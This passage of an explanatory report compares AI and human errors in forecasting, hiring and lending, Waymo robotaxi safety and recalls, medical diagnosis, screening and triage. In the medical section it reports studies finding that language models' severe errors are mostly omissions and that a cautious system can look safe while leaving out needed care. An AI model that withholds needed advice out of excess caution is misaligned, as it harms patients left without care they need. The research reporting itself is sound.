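With three independent forecasters, the correlation ρ is 0 and averaging leaves 1/3 of the variance. With a ρ of 0.78, it leaves (1 + 2 × 0.78) / 3, or about 85%. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would hardly help, because the remaining share can never fall below ρ, so even a thousand would leave 78%.

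In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. For people in forecasting crowds, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would remove 53% of the error variance. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which averaging their forecasts would not correct.

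Part of the correlation comes from how Spiro measured error, as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose one forecaster says 60% to every question and another says 40%. Their errors are −0.4 and −0.6 when the event happens, and 0.6 and 0.4 when it doesn't. The correlation is 1, even though their forecasts always differ, because the same unforeseen outcomes determine both sets of errors. Some of the 0.78 therefore reflects how hard the future is to predict. For that reason, and because the human range comes from earlier research, the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

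Spiro's models are also old. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots statistically tied a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in spring 2025. The tie doesn't show whether the bots still tend to be wrong on the same questions. If they do, people who all consult such bots will be right more often than Spiro's models were, but will still tend to be wrong together.

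### How much agreement is too much?

Judging whether models are too similar requires a baseline for how often independent models would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of baseline can determine the verdict. "Monoculture" means that many decisions rely on one model or on models that make similar errors.

The simplest baseline uses only each model's overall accuracy, as the kappa for error consistency does. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones right, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model is wrong on 25% of questions, so the baseline for both being wrong is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. But even if their errors on each question are independent, they will both be wrong on (0.05² + 0.45²) / 2, or 10.25%. The extra overlap comes entirely from the hard questions.

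Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two collections of multiple-choice questions that Kim and colleagues had used, but adjusted for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative.

That doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the team had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but the resemblance appeared once the comparison included models from other companies. In the larger and more varied collection, the models fell into two groups that matched their origins better than their strengths, which is evidence of some real monoculture. The team also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any agreement.

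The right baseline depends on the question. A researcher testing whether similar training has made models alike should allow for difficulty. Someone using one model to check another should look at the raw overlap in their errors, because a shared error goes undetected whatever its cause.

### Rejected everywhere by the same error

Overlap in errors matters most to a person who needs only one "yes". Suppose a creditworthy woman applies to five banks, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing her. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five use the same model, the chance is one in five, and applying to more banks that use it doesn't lower it.

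Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which language models scored real CVs and every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When 20 firms used different language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so their rejections were not necessarily errors.

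The effect on applicants as a group is less clear. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so the number of people hired didn't depend on how the firms chose. When all the firms used the same model, offers went to fewer people, who could then pick the jobs they liked best, and the average successful applicant got a more attractive job. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who sent one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. But the best-qualified applicants were less likely to be hired under a single model than when firms used several.

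Whether separate models would protect the woman at the bank depends on why the models make errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by the training data. If the errors come from randomness, each bank can train its own version on the same data with a different random start, and the probability that all the versions fail together may fall quickly.

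In the second case, retraining doesn't help. Suppose the woman belongs to a group of reliable borrowers who make up one in 1,000 applicants, and the banks share a dataset of 1,000 past loans. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the dataset contains nobody from her group. Every model trained on that dataset may then refuse her, however accurate the model is on everyone else. With 5,000 loans, the chance that her group is missing falls to 0.7%.

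Human loan officers whose judgments vary at random would treat equally reliable borrowers differently, which is unfair, but a borrower wrongly refused by one officer could try another. A shared model gives identical applications the same result, so it can wrongly refuse the same person every time.

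## Do driverless cars make fewer mistakes than human drivers?

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so they too can all make the same error. Driving is one of the better places to compare machine and human errors, because robotaxis share the streets with human drivers and the authorities keep crash records for both. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had far fewer injury crashes than people have over the same distance, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

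### The crash record

Waymo compares its cars with an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates amount to about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58. The totals include crashes that other drivers caused. Three is a small number, so luck may have helped. But even if the true average for that distance were nine, the reduction would be 84%.

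Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They found that Waymo had significantly lower rates for all three outcomes, and that none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

### How the human benchmark works

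To calculate how often human drivers crash, Waymo's researchers divide the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. They count vehicles rather than crashes because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but its rate would look twice as high if it were compared with one crash per 200 miles.

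The researchers then weight the human figures by where the robotaxis drive. Suppose people have 8 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre, so their average is 3.2. If the robotaxis do 70% of their driving in the centre, they should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2, or 6.2.

The last adjustment accounts for crashes that are never reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 68 police records represent about 100 crashes. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, so its researchers raise the human rate to match. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The 32% is a national estimate and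 may be wrong for particular cities. But airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction as injury crashes, and the researchers didn't correct those for underreporting.

San Francisco has a large influence on the average. Its benchmark is 6.71, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the city accounts for about 54% of the expected human crashes with only 30% of Waymo's miles. In the other four areas combined, Waymo had about 73% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

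### Weak points in the comparison

Waymo's researchers developed the method, and the company supplies the mileage data. Outsiders can check the crash counts, because operators must report crashes to NHTSA and the reports are public. Insurance claims offer a partial check from a different source. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years.

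The benchmark is an average across all drivers, including those who are drunk, texting or speeding. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but researchers lack data on how far such people drive, so they can't easily calculate that group's crash rate. Sober, attentive drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82% below the average to match Waymo's.

Some robotaxis also travel empty, so no occupant can get hurt. This can't explain a 93% fall in crashes that injure pedestrians, or the fall in airbag deployments, since the airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Time of day is a harder problem. People crash more late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so the benchmark can't be adjusted for when the robotaxis drive. The robotaxis also get some human help, since a car in a confusing situation can request information from a remote worker.

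### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough to produce a statistically significant result. If human drivers on these streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have 2.7 on average over 271.3 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have none about 7% of the time, so even a record of no fatal crashes over that distance would not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

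The 95% fall in crashes with a serious injury or death makes it likely that Waymo's cars are also in fewer fatal crashes, but it can't show how many fewer. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a simulation includes only crashes that people have had, so it can't reveal new ways a driverless car might kill someone.

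### Where the reduction comes from

The improvement is much larger for some types of injury crash than for others.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

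Intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Kusano and colleagues had found the same 96% reduction there, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Human drivers at intersections must watch several directions at once and may be distracted or misjudge a gap. A car with sensors on all sides is less likely to make those mistakes.

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. A plausible reason is that a driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but can do little about the one behind. Waymo's total includes any crash in which another car runs into a robotaxi that has braked needlessly, but the published figures don't show how often a robotaxi had done so or which vehicle was behind.

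### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a news report that one of its robotaxis had come out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, in this case a software update the cars had already received.

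NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new software, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as being in the way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The car had detected the bus, so it misread the context rather than the signal. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

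The update reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the school district in Austin reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further cases in Austin from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the fix. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

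The fix may have worked even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted almost a year. If the cars passed 10 buses a month before the fix and 2 a month after it, there would be 20 incidents before and about 23 after, despite an 80% drop in the monthly rate. The fleet also grew, which could have added incidents. The regulator could still judge such a fix inadequate, since the law requires drivers to stop every time.

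Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't include a figure. A fair comparison would need the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus for both people and robotaxis, which can't be calculated from the crash data.

### Closed lanes and a hidden officer

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 because their software could let them enter and drive in freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software might fail to recognise the construction zone, give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a reprint of the regulator's summary.

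The problem came back in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and, on 19 November, filed two more recalls.

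The first recall covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a repair. The second covers intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic, and it follows a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a robotaxi had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

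An officer's order to stop still applies when a lorry passes between the officer and the car, and a human driver would normally remember it and wait. If software acts only on what the sensors currently detect, it may respond as if the officer had left and go back to following the traffic light. The short public description fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

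Reports give different figures for how many cars the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488, which includes both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. The June filing, which covered only the fifth generation, lists the same number, so the report may have reused the older figure. The 4,488 figure also fits the rise in earlier filings, from 3,067 cars in December 2025 to 3,791 in May in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The May recall was for cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

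### How both records can be true

Waymo's comparison counts injuries and airbag deployments, so a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect the results. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says its cars have driven too little for a statistical comparison, so the closed-lane errors would be missing even if they had caused injuries. The published data also end before the 11 incidents in October and November.

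Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. This makes temporary faults harder to see. A fault that doubles the risk in one situation for two months can have little effect on the average.

Human drivers and robotaxis also make different kinds of errors. Speeding, alcohol and distraction are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo designs its cars to avoid all three. The robotaxis' known failures happened mostly where something had changed the usual rules of the road, such as a bus's stop arm, a row of cones or an officer's hand signal. These situations are a small part of driving, so a car can handle them badly and still have a low crash rate per mile.

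But a lack of collisions doesn't show that these errors are harmless. Most cars that pass a stopped bus hit nobody, because no child is crossing at that moment. If robotaxis had passed 100 stopped buses without a collision, the risk could still be as high as 3% per pass. A fleet can therefore reduce injuries overall while increasing the danger to schoolchildren or road workers.

### One fault or fix for the whole fleet

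A person who misunderstands the school-bus rule endangers people only where that person drives. Waymo's 2025 software release put the same mistake into about 3,000 cars within weeks. Waymo decided on a correction on 30 October and had installed it in every affected car by 17 November, far faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

Installing an update quickly doesn't ensure that it works, as the later school-bus incidents show. An update can also cause a new problem. The school-bus fault appeared when a change to the prediction software interacted with an older feature that had not caused this behaviour before. Engineers therefore have to test an update in situations it wasn't meant to affect, including rare ones. Showing that such failures are rare can take thousands of encounters with stopped buses. A large fleet can collect these quickly on public roads, but a faulty update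 would put children at those bus stops at risk.

The operator can also take every car off the affected roads at once, as Waymo did on freeways in November. That limits the harm while engineers look for the cause, but makes passengers' trips longer. This works only after somebody has noticed the fault. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known school-bus error on 22 September 2025, but engineers didn't identify the cause until October.

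## Do medical AI systems make fewer mistakes than clinicians?

Most medical AI works alongside a clinician, so many studies compare clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't. In breast screening, radiologists with AI support miss fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. On written cases, the best language models name the right diagnosis more often than physicians do. But in the largest trial of its kind, people who asked a chatbot about a set of symptoms did worse than people who relied on web searches or their own judgement.

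### Missed cancers and false alarms

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10, with one radiologist reading those that scored 9 or less and two reading those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

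Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They count a cancer as missed if it was found before the next screening round or within two years. The table combines their figures with the panel's detection rates.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
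| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found later | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women called back | about 15 | about 15 |

Sensitivity was therefore 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI support and 73.8% with double reading. The radiologists missed about 20% of cancers with AI support and about 26% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were equally common.

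Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the cancers found at screening, shown in the first row of the table. AI support found 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 appeared later, a difference small enough to be chance. The two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so the other 1.2 per 1,000 would presumably have appeared after more than two years, or would never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them didn't help the women. The panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

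The trial doesn't show that the software reads mammograms better than a radiologist. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) compared the two on nearly 14,000 old examinations, 1,254 of them from women with breast cancer. When the software's threshold was set to raise as many false alarms as the first radiologist, it found 68.3% of the cancers and the radiologist found 68.6%. According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI beat radiologists in studies where they read a test set, but did about as well as radiologists when compared with their original readings in real screening.

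AI support probably helps because the software and the radiologists miss partly different cancers. The Norwegian sample included 305 cancers that screening had failed to detect, and the software gave its highest score to 40% of those women's original mammograms, compared with about 9% of mammograms from women without cancer.

### Radiology reports drafted by AI

Newer systems draft the whole radiology report, which the radiologist then corrects. In November 2026, the company Aidoc released a preliminary study of its drafting system, First Read, covering more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality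 With First Read AI* (2026). For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% with First Read and 4.8% without it.

A discrepancy can be a missed finding or a false alarm, so these rates don't show which of the two became rarer. The study also comes from the manufacturer. If the radiologists chose when to use First Read, they may have used it on easier scans. An earlier study at Northwestern University in Chicago found a smaller benefit. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that AI drafts of X-ray reports made documentation 15.5% more efficient and left accuracy unchanged.

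Radiologists' error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites errors in as many as 15–20% of reports in busy Chinese hospitals, but only 3–5% of those errors, or at most 1% of all reports, posed a real risk of delay or harm.

### Diagnosis from medical records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest comparison on real cases. It used 76 cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians each read the text of the patient's record as it stood at three moments and listed the likely diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

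| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 was right in 51 cases, one physician in 42 and the other in 38. Its lead was largest when the record contained the least information, and was no longer statistically significant by admission. Two physicians are too few to represent the profession, and the two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time. However, o1 dates from December 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

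The AI and the doctors both worked only from text. A doctor at the bedside can also see how distressed the patient is and look at the scans. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, which a list of diagnoses doesn't settle. Higher average accuracy also doesn't guarantee fewer dangerous misses. In a separate set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss were on each list. An early version of o1 typically included 92% of them, not significantly more than the doctors did.

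### Consultations in which each side asks the questions

A medical record contains answers to questions that somebody else chose to ask. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) removed that help by having physicians and AI systems question a simulated patient. They wrote 150 fictional primary-care cases in Polish. Eight physicians (five specialists and three still in training) each handled some of the cases. Four general language models and Doctorina, a commercial system built on such models, handled all of them.

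| | Exact diagnosis | Exact diagnosis or a listed alternative | Poor or very poor treatment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 70.7% | 82.0% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% | 26.3% |

In the middle column, diagnoses that the case's author listed as reasonable alternatives also count as correct. By that standard, the physicians did better than Gemini and slightly better than GPT-5.6. Most of the physicians' wrong answers were among the listed alternatives. Gemini's answer was neither the correct diagnosis nor a listed alternative in 21% of cases, compared with 15% for the physicians. Counting only exact matches therefore exaggerates how far the physicians were behind.

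The study comes from Doctorina's vendor, so Doctorina's score warrants more caution than those of the general models, which the vendor had no reason to inflate. The typed interview may also have suited the chatbots better than the physicians. An older review of 83 studies that Nkansah and colleagues cite found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, though AI did worse than expert physicians. The review rated 76% of those studies as being at high risk of bias.

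All five AI systems misdiagnosed the same eight of the 150 cases, and in seven of those eight, every physician who saw the case got it wrong too. If the physicians' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI systems' mistakes, one would expect about three such cases. Some errors also came from random variation. When the team ran Doctorina a second time, the verdict on its diagnosis changed from right to wrong or the reverse in 15% of cases.

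### Harmful advice and missing advice

A correct diagnosis can still lead to bad care. An error of commission is a harmful recommendation, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. An error of omission leaves out something the patient needs, such as a test for a blood clot. If a patient needs ten things done and a model recommends seven of them plus one that is harmful, it has made one error of commission and three of omission.

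*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering, and found that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The test used 100 real questions that physicians had sent to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm they would do, regardless of what a particular patient might want. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases.

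Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, even though it involves no errors of commission. A cautious system can therefore look safe when evaluators check only for bad recommendations.

*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in six models. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 points of harm from omissions and 0.09 from commissions, while Mistral Large's scores were much closer, at 0.86 and 0.61. Training a model to avoid dangerous statements may shift its errors towards omission, but it doesn't have to increase the harm from omissions. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score of the six (0.79) and a low commission score (0.16), although its result deserves some suspicion because Opus also did the scoring.

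*KlinikeBench* (2026) requires a model to question a patient, order the right tests and name the disease. Claude Opus 5 got 90.7% of diagnoses right and asked 89.9% of the required questions, but completed only 44.1% of the required actions with its tools. It met every requirement in 29.4% of tasks, the best result among 31 models. One forgotten test fails the whole task, so a busy doctor might also fail many of them.

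Part of the cause may be brevity. When Wu and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged complete answers, the general language models improved but the clinical tools got worse, perhaps because they already covered most of what was needed and what they added was less sound. A developer who penalises long answers to stop a chatbot from padding could make its medical advice less safe.

The evidence on clinicians is less direct. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI helped, but physicians using it still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good suggestions the chatbot had just given them, whereas critics of medical AI usually fear that physicians will rely on it too much. They also thought of appropriate actions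 that the chatbot hadn't suggested, so a plan combining both sets of ideas would have scored higher than either set alone.

Clinicians clearly make many errors of omission too. That experiment doesn't settle whether omissions account for as large a share of clinicians' severe errors as of the machines'. In mammography, misses are rarer than false alarms but more harmful. Double reading in the Swedish trial produced about eight false alarms for every missed cancer.

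### Triage and advice to the public

Triage means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. Sending home a person who needs emergency care is under-triage, and sending a person with a cold to hospital is over-triage.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. When the researchers entered the scenarios into the chatbots themselves, the chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right level of care just over 56% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. When participants described the scenario in their own words, correct identification of the condition fell below 35%. Bean and colleagues conclude that people would do better with a web search or their own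 judgement. The chatbots were 2024 models, including GPT-4o.

Even with a perfect description, the chatbots got the urgency wrong in more than two cases in five. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI, attributes this to models learning mainly from textbooks and case reports, which contain many diagnoses but little of the judgement about urgency that doctors pick up through experience. Wording also mattered. Two participants started with the same bad headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can signal an emergency, but described them differently and got different advice.

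The 56% figure combines under-triage with over-triage, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the mistakes were. It also can't show that chatbots triage worse than doctors without clinicians' answers to the same scenarios. Doctors sometimes disagree about urgency, and a nurse on a telephone helpline has to work from a similar description.

Other studies of health advice give very different error rates, largely because they define errors differently:

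- About half of the answers were problematic in a study covered by CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Its questions deliberately steered the chatbots towards misinformation. The New Daily (2026) points out that this probably overstates the error rate for ordinary questions, and that the study used the free chatbots of February 2025.
- About 24% were inaccurate in research from Pennsylvania State University, according to ICT&health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors* (2026).
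- Between 5% and 13% were unsafe in a study of 222 patient questions and four older models, which *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites.

### Do written cases predict results with real patients?

Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, a BMJ column, compares chatbots' exam results with drugs that work in a test tube but not in the body. The writer of an exam case has already done much of a doctor's work by deciding, for example, that a stiff neck matters and a sore knee doesn't. The written case includes the stiff neck, while a frightened patient may mention only the knee.

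The trial by Bean and colleagues supports this objection, since the same chatbots did well with the written scenario and badly with people. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* describes what went wrong. Some users gave incomplete information, and sometimes the chatbot misunderstood an important detail. But often the chatbot mentioned the right condition and the user missed or forgot it. Better medical knowledge in the chatbot would not have prevented that last kind of failure, though a clearer answer might have.

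Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the Boston study, replies in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model handled messy data from a real emergency department as well as tidy teaching cases. This answers the complaint about tidiness but not Salisbury's, because nurses and doctors had written those records after questioning the patients.

A better reply is that a model can ask its own questions, as the models in the Polish study did. Nkansah and colleagues also cite a randomised comparison in which Google's experimental system AMIE diagnosed trained patient actors by text message more accurately than primary-care physicians did. But simulated patients and actors know their symptoms and answer what they are asked, so they are easier to interview than many real patients. In other research the team cites, which used cases derived from real patients'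 data, general language models did worse than physicians, and worse still when they had to gather the information step by step.

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, objects to the choice of comparison. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), he argues that many people can't easily see or afford a doctor, and that a chatbot's advice is much better than none. For these people, the relevant comparison is with what they would do without a chatbot. Bean and colleagues tested roughly that, and their participants did better without the chatbot. Newer models that ask more questions and state the urgent point first might reverse the result, but only another trial with ordinary users could show whether they do.

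The objection is therefore strong against chatbots that patients consult alone, but much weaker against systems that give a second opinion to a doctor who has already examined the patient.

### Another hospital, another patient group

Medical AI faces a distribution shift when scans come from a different machine, or from a population with different bodies and diseases. Mammography software seems to have handled one such shift. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested a newer version of the MASAI software on Norwegian mammograms. Its AUC, the chance that a mammogram with cancer scores higher than one without, was 0.928. In a separate study, a model trained on the Norwegian programme's own images scored 0.925, so local training brought no visible advantage. However, this was a mild test because Norway's population resembles Sweden's.

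Updating the software can change its performance as much as moving it to a new hospital. The version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the Norwegian cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. For cancers that appeared after screening, the shares were nearly the same (45.0% and 44.5%), so the update mostly improved the software on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

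Language models are sensitive to smaller changes. Wu and colleagues had physicians alter details of their cases in ways that shouldn't affect the advice. Every model did worse on the altered versions, though the clinical tools declined less than the general models. Changing the language of a case can also reduce performance. Nkansah and colleagues cite a study of translated cases in which some models did worse in Polish and others did about equally well.

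It is harder to say whether clinicians lose as much accuracy with unfamiliar patients. In the Polish study, the physicians' accuracy fell from 63.9% on the simplest cases to 36.7% on the most complex, while Doctorina's fell only from 83.5% to 80.0%. The most complex group had only 15 cases, so the difference between the two declines could be due to chance. A complex case is also not the same as an unfamiliar one. For a fair test, researchers would have to give the new hospital's scans to both the software and radiologists from the old hospital.

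If screening moves to a population where cancer is rarer, a smaller share of alarms will be correct, and the drop will be about the same with AI support as with two radiologists working without it. If cancer were half as common as in the Swedish population, the share of called-back women who have cancer would fall from 30% to 18% with AI support, and from 25% to 14% with two radiologists alone.

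## Who judges a person's wishes better, a machine or another person?

Two patients with the same disease may want different treatments, and a doctor can usually ask them. If a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia and left no written instructions, the doctor normally turns to a surrogate, most often a partner or close relative, who tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates often get this wrong, and researchers have begun to test whether software does better. Chatbots, by contrast, often respond to exactly what a user wants but give it too much weight.

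### How often relatives are right

Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether the surrogate chose correctly, so researchers use imaginary situations. They might ask a person whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if they were in a coma and unlikely to wake, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. If they tossed a coin whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 36% of the answers.

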